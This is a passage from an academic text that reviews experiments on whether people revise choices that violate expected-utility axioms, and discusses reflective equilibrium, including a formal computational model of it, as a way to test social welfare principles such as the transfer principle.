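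The kind of violation did change. At first, the 60 people who violated the axiom were split fairly evenly between the common pair of answers and its reverse, which combines the gamble on 500 with the 11 per cent chance of 100. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators gave the common pair. Most people who had given the reverse pair abandoned it when they read the argument for the axiom, perhaps because nobody has a good argument for that pair. There is a good argument for the common pair, and more people switched to it than away from it.

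If the experimenters had given an argument only to the people who broke the axiom, more than half would have corrected themselves, and that would have looked like strong support for Savage.

### Accepting a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid pressure from the experimenter by asking people whether they accepted an axiom before they made choices that could violate it. A participant who later saw a conflict would be comparing her choices with a rule she had already accepted, not with an economist's advice.

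Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six axioms, which the researchers presented as diagrams with coloured circles for lotteries. Besides transitivity and independence, there were four others:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are available.
- First-order stochastic dominance means choosing a lottery that gives at least as good a chance as another of winning more than any given amount.
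- Branch independence means that a person's choice between two lotteries does not change when a part they have in common is replaced.
- Consistency means making the same choice whenever the same two options come up.

For each axiom, participants decided whether to let the rule settle a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves. The later choice could determine their pay, so someone who expected to disagree with the rule had a reason to decline it. Participants also made this decision for the opposite of each axiom, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. People who accepted rules only to please the experimenter or to save effort would presumably accept these opposite rules too.

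On average, about 85 per cent of participants accepted an axiom, and 11 per cent accepted its opposite. The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which had led to violations in earlier studies. Accepting an axiom did not help people to follow it. Those who had accepted it broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had declined it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

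Whenever a participant's choices conflicted with a rule she had accepted, she saw both on one screen. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table also includes an online version with 500 participants, which focused on independence.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left unresolved | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
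| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposites of the axioms | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Across the six axioms, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom more than three times as often as they gave up the axiom. When the rules were the opposites of the axioms, they more often gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but they do not claim this of violations in general.

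The evidence for independence is much weaker. Almost half the conflicts in the laboratory remained unresolved. Online, people changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence exactly as often as to fit independence itself. There is no good reason to follow the opposite rule, so these revisions are poor evidence that people saw the merits of the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck plausibly attribute the similarity partly to less attentive answers online, but inattentive revisions do not support the axiom either.

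The online participants also answered ten questions designed to measure cognitive reflection. Among those with below-average scores, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit independence and 17 per cent gave it up. Among those with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. If Mongin is right that researchers should give special attention to the more reflective participants, these results do not favour independence. The test is a crude measure of judgement about risk, but these figures do not suggest that people accept independence once they think more carefully.

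### Testing the axioms separately

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data so that people with several violations of an axiom did not count more than those with one. They compared how often participants revised their choices towards each axiom and towards its opposite. The difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The other four axioms may still appeal to people. For example, participants corrected 79 per cent of their violations of consistency, but there were only seven violations of its opposite to compare them with.

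They then repeated the test of irrelevant alternatives online with 451 Americans, after registering their plan. This time 78 per cent accepted the axiom, but 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent accepted both. On average, participants who had accepted and broken the axiom changed their choices to correct 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The corresponding averages in the original laboratory data were 71 and 17 per cent.

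The replication therefore confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. Even for one of the two best-supported axioms, participants usually did not change their choices to fit the rule. Inattention online may explain part of the decline, as Bayle and colleagues suggest, and the number of people who accepted two contradictory rules is some evidence for this.

They offer two explanations of why so few people corrected their violations of independence. People may reject the axiom on reflection, or they may not recognise that they have violated it, because it involves mixtures of lotteries and is hard to apply. Only the first explanation counts against the axiom. Revision rates cannot show which explanation is correct, so researchers would also have to test whether each participant could work out what the axiom required in her own case.

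### A design that gives people reasons to object

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. Sensible rules may look more attractive next to their absurd opposites, and people who had declined an axiom could not confirm that they meant to break it. In their own experiment at the University of Bonn, 237 participants considered four axioms without the opposites. The instructions called each axiom a "choice assistant" rather than a rule. Participants saw all the choices relating to an axiom together and could revise every relevant decision, including those that involved no conflict.

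Herweg and colleagues also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break an axiom. In one choice, the prizes in euros depended on which of four events occurred.

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of 30 euros, but A gives a 42 per cent chance of 9 euros and B only a 38 per cent chance. Stochastic dominance therefore requires choosing A. A person might still choose B because, if the last event occurs, A pays nothing when B would have paid 30 euros. She could also regret choosing B, since it may pay 9 euros when A would have paid 30, but that loss is smaller.

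At the start, an average of 61 per cent of participants accepted each axiom. Only 40 per cent accepted branch independence, compared with 82 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. The common Allais answers violate this axiom, since the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. The absence of absurd alternatives may not explain the whole gap, because the samples and descriptions of the axiom also differed. But a high acceptance rate under one presentation evidently does not carry over to another.

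Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and as intentional if she ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. Of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions, about 70 per cent were intentional. Stochastic dominance was the exception, with roughly equal numbers of mistakes and intentional violations.

This classification favors critics of the axioms, since someone who declined an axiom because she did not understand it, and then left her choices alone, would count as violating it intentionally. Nielsen and Rehbeck's classification favors the axioms. It would count someone as having corrected a mistake even if she changed her choices only to remove a conflict from the screen. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore be about how to classify people who are confused or indifferent.

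### Reconsidering judgements about society

Studies that ask people to reconsider their judgements about distribution have been simpler. Amiel and Cowell let students change their earlier answers after reading the axiom stated in words, but few did. Jancewicz's ten interviews were closer to MacCrimmon's conversations.

Studies of health inequality have given respondents more help. Robson and co-authors in 2017, and Cookson and co-authors in 2018, used feedback on people's answers and a video of opposing arguments. They found an inequality aversion of about 10 for differences in health between income groups. For the quality-adjusted life expectancies of 74 and 62 years in the later Dutch survey, an e of 10 would make a small gain to the worse-off group count about 5.9 times as much as the same gain to the better-off group. People therefore seem to give strong priority to the less healthy even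 after hearing the case against it. To learn how much the help changed people's minds, researchers also need answers from before it or from a comparison group.

Some French respondents moved away from welfarism, a standard model, when they changed their ranking after Tarroux told them the tax rates. This would count against welfarism if the second answer were always the more considered one, but the respondents had only received new information. Nobody had told them that changing their ranking conflicted with welfarism or explained why a welfarist would ignore the rates.

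Explanations can also create the views they are meant to clarify. Schokkaert and Tarroux warn that explaining concepts such as prioritarianism before asking about them may strongly influence the answers of people who are new to them. This is a serious problem when studying judgements about society, because many respondents have no settled view beforehand.

### From "people revise towards the axiom" to "the axiom is right"

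People might revise towards an axiom because they have seen that it is correct, but they might also do so because they defer to the experimenter, want to look consistent, or have heard the arguments on only one side.

The most familiar worry about such designs is that participants' deference influences the results, which economists call a demand effect. The Osnabrück results count against the simplest version of this worry. If participants had merely done what the text recommended, the arguments for and against the axiom should have persuaded people equally often. The argument for the axiom persuaded 53 per cent of its readers, while Allais's argument brought 36 per cent of its readers to the common pair. But people who had first broken the axiom may have been less sure of their answers and so easier to persuade. A group that chose twice without reading anything would show how many people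 switch anyway. Such a comparison matters because, according to Herweg and colleagues, studies that simply let people repeat or revise their choices have mostly found that the choices move closer to expected utility theory.

Neutral wording reduces the pressure to defer. The Osnabrück instructions stated that participants did not have to follow the economists' arguments. Nielsen and Rehbeck told their participants that the rule would have led to a different choice. But few people like to be called inconsistent, and Herweg and colleagues object that the instructions also described choices as "inconsistent" with the rule.

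The wish to look consistent is harder to remove, because the method works by showing people a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested rules they expected nobody to want, and participants who had accepted one of these changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of conflicts. If the same wish affected choices with the real axioms, it accounts for a substantial part of the 47 per cent. The comparison is rough, since the people who accepted absurd rules may have been unusual.

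An explicit option to keep the conflict also helps, because then nobody has to invent a resolution. A person can reasonably keep a conflict if she thinks a rule gives good results in general, and so trusts it with choices she has not seen, but wants to make an exception in a particular case. She may also keep it just because she is tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where declining a rule cost a dollar, participants accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33 per cent of them unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. Researchers should therefore present only a few conflicts and ask anyone who keeps one why.

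The greatest danger is probably presenting only one side of the argument. Both Savage's and Allais's arguments changed many people's minds in Osnabrück, where each participant read only the argument against her own answers. In a further experiment from the same university, reading both arguments rather than one did not affect how many participants switched. That is reassuring about the Allais choices, where the opposing reasons are fairly easy to think of. It may not hold for a social welfare function, because its defenders have had decades to refine their case and most respondents are hearing it for the first time.

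A delayed retest would show whether a revision lasts. In the experiments by Nielsen and Rehbeck and by Herweg and colleagues, people accepted the axioms, made their choices and revised them in a single session of at most about an hour and a half. A participant may go along with an argument while it is on the screen and return to her old view the following week. The retest also needs a comparison group, because answers drift even when nobody has tried to change them, as they did within a week in Hufe and Weishaar's study.

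On one view, nothing more is needed once a revision passes all these checks. Herweg and colleagues attribute to the economist Itzhak Gilboa the proposal that a person's behaviour is subjectively irrational only if she would want to change it once she understood the axiom and what her choices implied. An axiom could then be right for Savage but wrong for Allais. This account is attractive for private gambles, where each person can follow her own standard, but less useful for a social welfare function, because a government needs a single ranking of distributions for everybody. If half the population accepts the transfer principle after reflection and half rejects it, the government can learn from the revisions what each person thinks, but not whose judgement to follow.

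### A test of the transfer principle

A researcher could apply these controls to the Alfaland question. She would first ask people, as spectators, whether they want the transfer principle to choose between two unseen distributions of real money among strangers, or want to choose themselves. She would ask a separate group about the opposite principle, that moving money from a poorer to a richer person is an improvement, so that its absurdity could not make the transfer principle look better by comparison. Both groups would then compare the distributions (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13).

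People whose answer conflicted with the principle would learn that the two lists differ by one unit, which moves from the person with 7 to the person with 4. To check that they had understood, she could ask them which list the principle favours. Some would then read an argument for the principle, such as that the person with 4 has less and so a stronger claim to the unit. Some would read the argument against it, that the transfer passes over the poorest person and leaves her further behind the next poorest. A third group would read both arguments, and a fourth would read neither. All could then change their answer, give up the principle or keep both. People whose answer had agreed with the principle would go through the same steps, because they might have agreed without noticing what it implied.

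A few weeks later, she would ask the same people about a different set of incomes with the same structure. If those who had read both arguments still favoured the principle more than those who had read nothing, deference and one-sided argument would not explain the difference well. If only those who had read just the argument for the principle had shifted towards it, and most had shifted back by the retest, she would have measured only how persuasive that argument was.

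## Adjusting the model and the judgements to each other

Even after such a retest, a theorist may face a conflict between the transfer principle and the judgement that the Alfaland transfer makes things worse. Some respondents will have kept that judgement after hearing both sides, and she may share it. Reflective equilibrium is a method for deciding what to give up. Philosophers describe it in different ways, but most versions include these steps:

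1. Collect judgements about the topic at every level of generality.
2. Filter out judgements made in poor conditions.
3. State candidate principles that would account for the rest.
4. Find the conflicts between principles and judgements.
5. Revise whichever side has less to be said for it.
6. Bring in rival theories and background knowledge, and revise again.
7. Stop when nothing presses for further change.

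Cunningham notes that Daniels allowed a thinker to start from judgements, principles or background theories and move between them in any order.

### Collecting judgements

Rawls thought that people have considered judgements at all levels of generality, from particular cases to abstract conditions. In a test of prioritarianism, these might include a verdict on the Alfaland transfer, the conviction that a benefit matters more to someone who has less, and the condition of anonymity. A principle is a candidate for representing the theorist's views, but it can also be a judgement, which is a view she holds. If she finds the transfer principle convincing in itself, it has some support before she compares it with any case.

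The theorist's choice of judgements can influence the result. McPherson (2015), in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, points out that giving general principles priority over verdicts on cases would make standard forms of consequentialism much easier to defend. Collecting only verdicts would create the opposite bias. Surveys that ask people to compare pairs of distributions collect only verdicts, so a theorist who relies on such surveys also needs to ask people about their general convictions.

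### Which judgements to filter out

The definition of a considered judgement excludes judgements made in poor conditions. Rawls also discarded judgements made hesitantly or with little confidence. Joseph Raz objected that if the aim is to describe a person's moral capacity, it is self-defeating to leave out some of her moral judgements. A person will probably give up an unconfident judgement when it conflicts with her others, but that is no reason to exclude it from the start.

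The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger with a person who has far-right commitments but is somewhat drawn to equality and liberty. He is unsure about these values, so the filter would remove them before any argument could strengthen them, but it would keep the prejudices he is sure of. T. M. Scanlon defends a weaker version of the filter as a practical compromise, since nobody can account for all of their judgements.

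Raz's argument seems stronger, especially when the judgements come from surveys. Many people hesitate over questions about inequality, and excluding them could leave mainly people with settled political opinions. A theorist can instead record how confident people are in their judgements and be more willing to give up the less confident ones.

Other proposals make the filter looser or stricter. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), the introduction to a collection of papers on the method, describes a minimal definition by Michael Schmidt. Under it, a thinker starts from all her current beliefs and restricts herself to considered judgements only if she finds a reason to. At the other extreme, some philosophers would exclude every unjustified belief at the start. Defenders of the method mostly reply that a thinker can't know which beliefs are justified until she has compared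 them with the relevant theories.

Folke Tersman argues that a judgement does not count as considered, and should not enter the process, if equally competent people reject it. This rule would prevent a theorist from treating her own opinion as data when half of her respondents disagree. But it would also leave her with little to test the theories with, because the judgements everybody shares are often those on which the rival theories agree. Tersman accepts that a smaller set of judgements makes several theories more likely to fit. It seems better to keep a disputed judgement and give it less weight.

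### Whether the starting judgements are credible

Filtering out judgements made in bad conditions doesn't show that the rest are worth believing. Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's confidence in a moral belief makes it credible. If it doesn't, principles and judgements could agree perfectly and still be fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the objection with an example. Someone could calmly and sincerely judge that killing at random is morally required, with no stake in the matter, and the standard filter would let that judgement through.

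One reply is that the justification comes mainly from the process. A person who has compared her views with rival principles and resolved their contradictions usually has a more credible position than someone who has done neither. This is true, but the improved position may still not be credible.

A second reply compares the method with science. A scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism may follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, and few people would blame the procedure. Scanlon adds that other people need not accept someone's principles as justified, even if that person has searched conscientiously for an equilibrium. This answers Kelly and McGrath's example, but it makes reaching equilibrium weaker support for someone's principles than it first seemed.

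Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that the method balances two views of justification. On the first, beliefs are justified by fitting together. On the second, some beliefs have some credibility of their own, though they may be wrong. If Knight is right, a defender of the method has to explain where that initial credibility comes from. Surveys can help a little. If people still reject the Alfaland transfer after researchers have checked for misunderstanding, self-interest and false beliefs, their judgement is more credible than a first reaction. But ruling out known errors is not positive evidence that the judgement is true, so Brandt's objection still has some force.

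### Stating principles and finding conflicts

Ideally, a thinker would consider every principle that her judgements might plausibly fit. Rawls doubted that anybody could do this, and compared his own principles with a few familiar alternatives. For a social welfare function, the alternatives should include utilitarianism, maximin and at least one rule that takes account of the gaps between people. A theorist who considers only the Atkinson function can find the value of e that best fits her judgements, but she can't tell whether another formula would fit better.

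A principle implies a verdict on a case only when combined with beliefs about the facts. Brun and colleagues describe an example from Manuel Cordes. British law used to bar courts from re-examining a case. DNA testing changed what people believed about the evidence, so the rule came to clash with what they thought was right and was given up. Similarly, in Alfaland, the transfer principle for well-being need not conflict with the judgement if the poorest person feels worse off after the transfer. The theorist should therefore check her factual beliefs before she revises the principle or the judgement.

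### Which side to revise

Rawls described a fair situation for choosing principles, the original position, which is his version of the veil of ignorance. He worked out which principles people would choose in it and compared these with his convictions about justice. When they disagreed, he could change either the description of the situation or the convictions. He treated even convictions such as the wrongness of religious intolerance as only "provisional fixed points".

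Philosophers disagree about whether the judgements a thinker starts with should have priority over those she forms along the way. Elgin gives the initial judgements a presumption in their favour. A thinker can make almost any set of beliefs coherent by ignoring whatever doesn't fit, so Elgin thinks coherence is worth little unless it is tied to commitments that have some credibility of their own. Michael DePaul gives initial judgements no priority. He thinks the method should allow for moral conversions, such as those that may follow from reading Marx or Nietzsche, in which a person ends up with beliefs that have little connection with the old ones.

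They disagree less than it seems, because Elgin also lets new considerations displace old commitments when there is a reason. *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* (Baumberger and Brun 2021) develops her view and describes an equilibrium as a stable balance between the conservative pull of the initial commitments and the progressive pull of the thinker's epistemic goals.

A weak presumption in favour of initial judgements seems right for testing a model. Suppose a theorist becomes a prioritarian and her verdict on Alfaland changes to match. If the new verdict counted as much as the old one, adopting prioritarianism would itself produce evidence for it. She may still be right to change her mind, but her justification has to come from the reasons that led her to prioritarianism.

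### Rival theories and background knowledge

A narrow equilibrium may do little more than make a thinker's existing opinions more consistent. To reach a wide equilibrium, she also considers arguments for and against rival principles, devices such as the original position, and relevant theories from other fields. Rawls, for instance, tried to make his principles fit what was known about psychology and economics. A prioritarian might draw on a theory of how income affects well-being or of what makes someone the same person over time.

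These theories add support only if the thinker has independent reasons to accept them. Daniels therefore required that a background theory not rest on the same judgements as the principle it supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of someone who breaks this rule. She is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts this as a principle. She then defends it by arguing that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. But she believes the claim about responsibility only because she is already convinced that nobody should be very badly off, so her argument gives the principle no extra support.

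A defender of the transfer principle would make the same mistake if she argued that worse-off people have stronger claims to benefits but believed this only because she approves of the transfers. The argument that derives extra weight for the worse off from a principle about risk can avoid this mistake. If she accepts the risk principle because of her judgements about private gambles, the argument gives her a reason for prioritarianism that she did not already have.

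D. W. Haslett objected that the rule rewards people for holding back some of their judgements to use as support for a background theory. Carl Knight replied that a judgement that supports the principle does so whether or not the thinker chooses to use it that way. DePaul thought the rule superfluous, because someone who makes up background beliefs to suit her moral judgements is not following the method anyway.

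Daniels also worried that, even without deliberate circularity, a principle may fit a set of judgements by accident, just as a scientific generalisation may fit observations without being a law. Independent theories help expose the coincidence, and DePaul suggested that testing the principle on more cases would too. Estimates of inequality aversion in health support him, since an exponent that fits one gap in life expectancy seems to give implausible results for another. But more cases can't explain why the worse off should have priority, so a theorist has good reason to use both tests.

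### Evolved reactions and order effects

Background knowledge can also cast doubt on the judgements. Most people think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. Brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues showed more activity in areas linked to emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Peter Singer argues that we evolved a strong reaction only to killing at close range, because our ancestors could kill each other that way but not by diverting trolleys. He thinks it makes no moral difference how long a way of killing has been possible, and concludes that such judgements should not have the central role that reflective equilibrium gives them.

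Defenders can accept Singer's explanation without giving up the method. A thinker can exclude judgements that arose this way from the start, or include them and revise them once she learns their origin. Singer's argument also relies on the judgement that the age of a way of killing is morally irrelevant. His conclusion therefore depends on weighing some judgements against others, which is what defenders of the method recommend.

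A utilitarian could make a similar argument about Alfaland. Perhaps people dislike seeing the poorest person fall behind because they evolved to care about rank. But they may also have evolved to like sharing, which would cast equal doubt on the intuitive appeal of the transfer principle. The theorist would still have to decide whether rank matters morally.

Order and framing effects, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman found even in professional philosophers, are harder to deal with. People regard the order of the cases as irrelevant, so their judgements are unreliable by their own standards. Someone who knows only that order matters doesn't know which order produces the better judgement or how large a correction to make, which is a problem for the usual reply that people can compensate for an effect they know about.

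Surveys that vary the order of presentation can help. The theorist can keep a verdict that most people reach in every order, but should give very little weight to one that reverses when the order changes. She can use the results to identify which of her own judgements to distrust, although they do not remove her bias.

### When to stop

In an earlier entry on the method for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniels describes the best equilibrium as one that a thinker is not inclined to revise further, because she finds its parts together more credible than any alternative. Some of her beliefs must support or explain others, so a list of unrelated verdicts would not qualify even if it were consistent. An equilibrium need not be permanent, since a new argument or survey may lead her to revise it.

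Someone might also stop wanting to revise because she is tired or attached to her theory. She can guard against this by writing down what would make her start again, such as evidence that people who understand the transfer principle still reject it.

She may also finish without a formula. One variant of the method requires only that judgements at all levels of generality agree with each other, so philosophers who think ethics has no general principles can use it too. This result would disappoint somebody testing social welfare functions, but a fair test has to allow for the possibility that none of them is acceptable.

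### A formal model of the method

Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium do not specify how to weigh a theory's simplicity against the loss of a judgement. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, define this trade-off exactly in a model that a computer can run. In the model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, linked by valid arguments. The thinker has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. Her theory must be consistent. Her commitments may have conflicting implications, but she cannot accept both a sentence and its negation.

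Three scores measure how good her position is. Each is calculated as

score = 1 − x²

where x is the extent to which the position falls short. N is the number of sentences in the topic, counting each sentence and its negation once.

- **Account** measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Count 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but on which the thinker has no view. Dividing the total by N gives x.
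- **Systematicity** measures how much the theory covers with few principles. Subtract 1 from the number of principles, then divide by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
- **Faithfulness** measures how far the thinker has kept her initial commitments. Divide the number she has dropped or reversed by N. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

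Z = 0.35 · account + 0.55 · systematicity + 0.10 · faithfulness

Beisbart and colleagues use these weights for their illustrations and don't claim that they are the correct ones.

The thinker first chooses the theory that gives the highest overall score with her present commitments. She then keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that give the highest score. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. Every change raises the score and there are only finitely many positions, so the process always ends.

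In one of their examples, here with different letters, the thinker starts with five judgements, a to e. Principle P implies a, b and c but contradicts d. Principle Q implies c, d and e but contradicts b. The five judgements and two principles give the topic seven sentences. The scores in the table follow from the formulas.

| Step | What changes | Principles | Position on the five judgements | Z |
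|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory | Q and a | Accepts all five | 0.970 |
| 2 | Judgements | Q and a | Accepts a, c, d, e; rejects b | 0.987 |
| 3 | Theory | Q | Accepts a, c, d, e; rejects b | 0.991 |
| 4 | Judgements | Q | Accepts c, d, e; rejects b; no view on a | 0.992 |

At step 1, she adds a as a separate principle because Q does not imply it. Once she has given up b, the theory fits her judgements so well that she can afford to drop a from the theory. She then drops it as a judgement too. (P and e would have scored just as well at step 1, so the computer chose between the pairs at random.)

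The example casts doubt on Brandt's complaint that the method is "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices", since the thinker gives up two of her five judgements. Beisbart and colleagues point out that the method is more or less conservative depending on the weight given to faithfulness. But the last step is hard to defend. Nothing in Q contradicts a, and the thinker abandons it only because her theory does not imply it, for a gain of about 0.001. If a were a firm judgement about poverty, most people would sensibly keep it and look for a better theory.

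Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random sets of commitments. It reached a position with the highest possible score in 95 per cent of cases, and in three quarters of those the theory and commitments matched exactly. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model and three variants in many more situations. They found that the model's behaviour depends heavily on the weights and other details. Most final positions were consistent, but exact matches between theory and commitments were fairly rare.

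### Scoring the transfer principle

A simplified example with invented scores shows how the weights affect a choice between an axiom and a judgement. Suppose a theorist accepts the transfer principle and most of what it implies, but thinks the Alfaland transfer makes things worse. She can keep the axiom and drop the judgement, or she can keep the judgement and restrict the axiom to transfers that do not pass over anybody poorer than the recipient. If she restricts the axiom, she adds further principles for the remaining cases.

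| Option | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the axiom, drop the judgement | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Restrict the axiom, keep the judgement | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 |

Both options score 1 for account because the theory and the remaining judgements agree. The first loses 0.2 in faithfulness, which lowers its total score by 0.02 after weighting. The second loses 0.4 in systematicity, which lowers its total by 0.22. Keeping the axiom therefore scores 0.2 higher, largely because systematicity has more than five times the weight of faithfulness, and other weights could reverse the result.

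The invented scores correspond to a simpler formula, 1 − x, in which dropping one of five sentences reduces faithfulness to 0.8. With the squared formula, the same shortfalls would give 0.96 for faithfulness and 0.84 for systematicity. The totals would be 0.996 and 0.912, so the axiom would still score higher, but its lead would be less than half as large.

Freivogel and Cacean note that the original paper gives no reason for squaring x, and they also tested the simpler, unsquared formula, which makes the outcome more extreme. They show that if account has more weight than faithfulness, the theory and the commitments always match exactly in the best position. If faithfulness has more weight, the thinker always keeps every initial judgement. With the squared formula, the best position can be a compromise between the two, so the choice of formula can determine whether the thinker keeps a judgement.

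The model also leaves out information that should matter in the Alfaland case. It counts all commitments equally, so a judgement that people have kept after hearing both sides has no more weight than a first reaction. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, but without them the model can't represent the main result of asking respondents to reconsider.

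Another weakness is that any theory with a single principle gets the full score for systematicity, since subtracting 1 from the number of principles leaves zero. The transfer principle therefore scores no higher on systematicity than a principle that covers only one case, although the narrower principle would usually lose points for account. The score also doesn't depend on how complicated each principle is, so the theorist's restricted axiom would count as perfectly systematic if she could write it as one long sentence. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated principles off the list of sentences, but someone then has to decide what counts as complicated.

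The model represents a narrow equilibrium, though a researcher can include background theories by treating them as fixed. Including them could matter here because Chateauneuf and Moyes's proof implies that a theorist who restricts the axiom to keep her judgement must also give up every function that adds up a value for each income, including the Atkinson function. Someone with good independent reasons to accept separability would see this as a further reason against restricting the axiom.

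It is also hard to apply the model to a real debate. Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of a well-known paper on trolley cases has 25 sentences, each of which a thinker can accept, reject or leave open. The computer would therefore have to compare roughly 850 billion (3²⁵) sets of commitments each time it revised them. Freivogel and Cacean's variants, which change one sentence at a time, are more realistic, but they can stop at a position that is not the best. For now, the model is more useful for making a theorist state her trade-offs than for determining which axiom she should accept.

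### Whether the method is empty

Defenders of reflective equilibrium answered Singer by including his theory about evolution in the process, and they did the same with order effects. Singer regards a method that can absorb any criticism as "close to vacuous". Raz similarly thought that reflective equilibrium merely returns philosophers to their usual arguments about theories and methods.

McPherson makes the charge more precise by setting three tests for an account of method in ethics, and he argues that Rawls's account fails all of them. Such an account should answer doubts about whether ethical enquiry can succeed at all. It should help settle disputes about method, such as how much weight to give intuitions about cases. And it should be plausible in the face of objections.

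On the first test, McPherson draws on Rawls's description of his project as a study of people's moral conceptions that sets aside which one is correct. Bias and disagreement do not threaten such a study, because even a biased view can be described accurately. But describing a view accurately does not show that it is right, and the doubts about bias and disagreement return if the description is then used to work out what is right. Similarly, a social welfare function that fits the public's considered judgements in a survey describes what the public thinks, but showing that a government ought to follow it takes a further argument.

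Scanlon largely accepts the charge that reflective equilibrium is empty, since the method allows thinkers to consider every possible source of justification. But he denies that the method is vacuous, because it still has limits. It rules out declaring a class of judgements or principles justified before the process begins, as Bleichrodt and colleagues did when they treated every departure from expected utility theory as a mistake. It also rules out excluding a class of considered judgements from the process, as Singer did when he earlier proposed forgetting all our ordinary moral judgements.

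Scanlon's reply shows that the method has some content, but not that it can settle a dispute between people who already follow both rules. One theorist may give up the transfer principle because of Alfaland while another gives up the judgement, and neither has broken a rule. The formal model could be used to choose between these responses, but only after somebody had set the weights.

A related danger is that defenders will describe the method differently for each critic, for instance as very demanding when the charge is prejudice and as modest when the charge is that nobody could carry it out. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) argues that a single version can meet all the main objections, but suggests separating the method from the view that coherence is what justifies beliefs. A theorist who reports a result should say which version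 she used, including her filter, the priority she gave to initial judgements and the rival theories she considered. Readers can then check whether a different choice would have saved the axiom she rejected.

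## When several models survive the test

Two theorists can apply reflective equilibrium with equal care, and one may keep the transfer principle while the other gives it up. In cases of indeterminacy like this one, the evidence and the method leave more than one model, and the remaining models form the admissible set. How a theorist should respond depends on why several models remain. Respondents may disagree with each other, their answers may change over the years, one person may be able to reach several equilibria, or the public's answers may conflict with the theorist's equilibrium.

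### People who disagree

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden's comparison of Norwegian and American spectators is strong evidence of disagreement because it leaves little room for other explanations. As Schokkaert and Tarroux describe it, each spectator could choose among seven ways to divide the six dollars, and transferring money cost nothing. When chance had given all the money to one worker, the Norwegians were much more likely than the Americans to divide it equally. When the money had gone to the more productive worker, the most popular division in Norway gave that worker four dollars and the other worker two. This division was also popular among Americans, but so was leaving all six dollars with the more productive worker. The researchers had fixed how the workers came by the money, so different beliefs about luck and effort in the two economies are unlikely to explain the gap.

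Surveys about real economies don't have this advantage. In a model by the economists Alesina and Angeletos, low taxes make income depend heavily on effort, and people who see this support low taxes. High redistribution weakens that link, and people who see this support redistribution. Citizens of two such countries could agree that effort deserves a reward, be right about their own economies and still give opposite answers about taxes. To find out whether they disagree about justice, a researcher has to give both groups the same facts.

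Even real disagreement between countries does not always mean that two models survive. Most spectators in both Norway and the United States chose equality when chance had assigned the money, so a majority vote would have had the same result in both countries. Conversely, people at one university can disagree. Cettolin and Riedl had 90 students in Maastricht divide money between two people, one of whom would receive a guaranteed amount and the other a risky one. They worked out which of four views of justice best fitted each student's choices. Equal expected payoffs was the best fit for 43 per cent, utilitarianism for 36 per cent, equal payoffs after the event for 14 per cent and equal expected utility for 7 per cent.

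Part of this indeterminacy may come from the experiment's design. Schokkaert and Tarroux calculate that a prioritarian concerned with final outcomes would have made almost exactly the same choices as a utilitarian, so the 36 per cent may include prioritarians. Recruiting more students would not separate the two groups, but using different amounts or probabilities might.

### Answers that change over the years

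*A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time* (Gaertner, 2011) reports the answers of economics and business students at the University of Osnabrück in five years between 1989 and 2003. The students decided whether a small society should spend a sum of money on teaching a disabled person basic skills for daily life or on educating an intelligent child. The disabled person would be worse off than the child either way. Three further versions raised the number of children who would benefit from the same sum to two, three and four.

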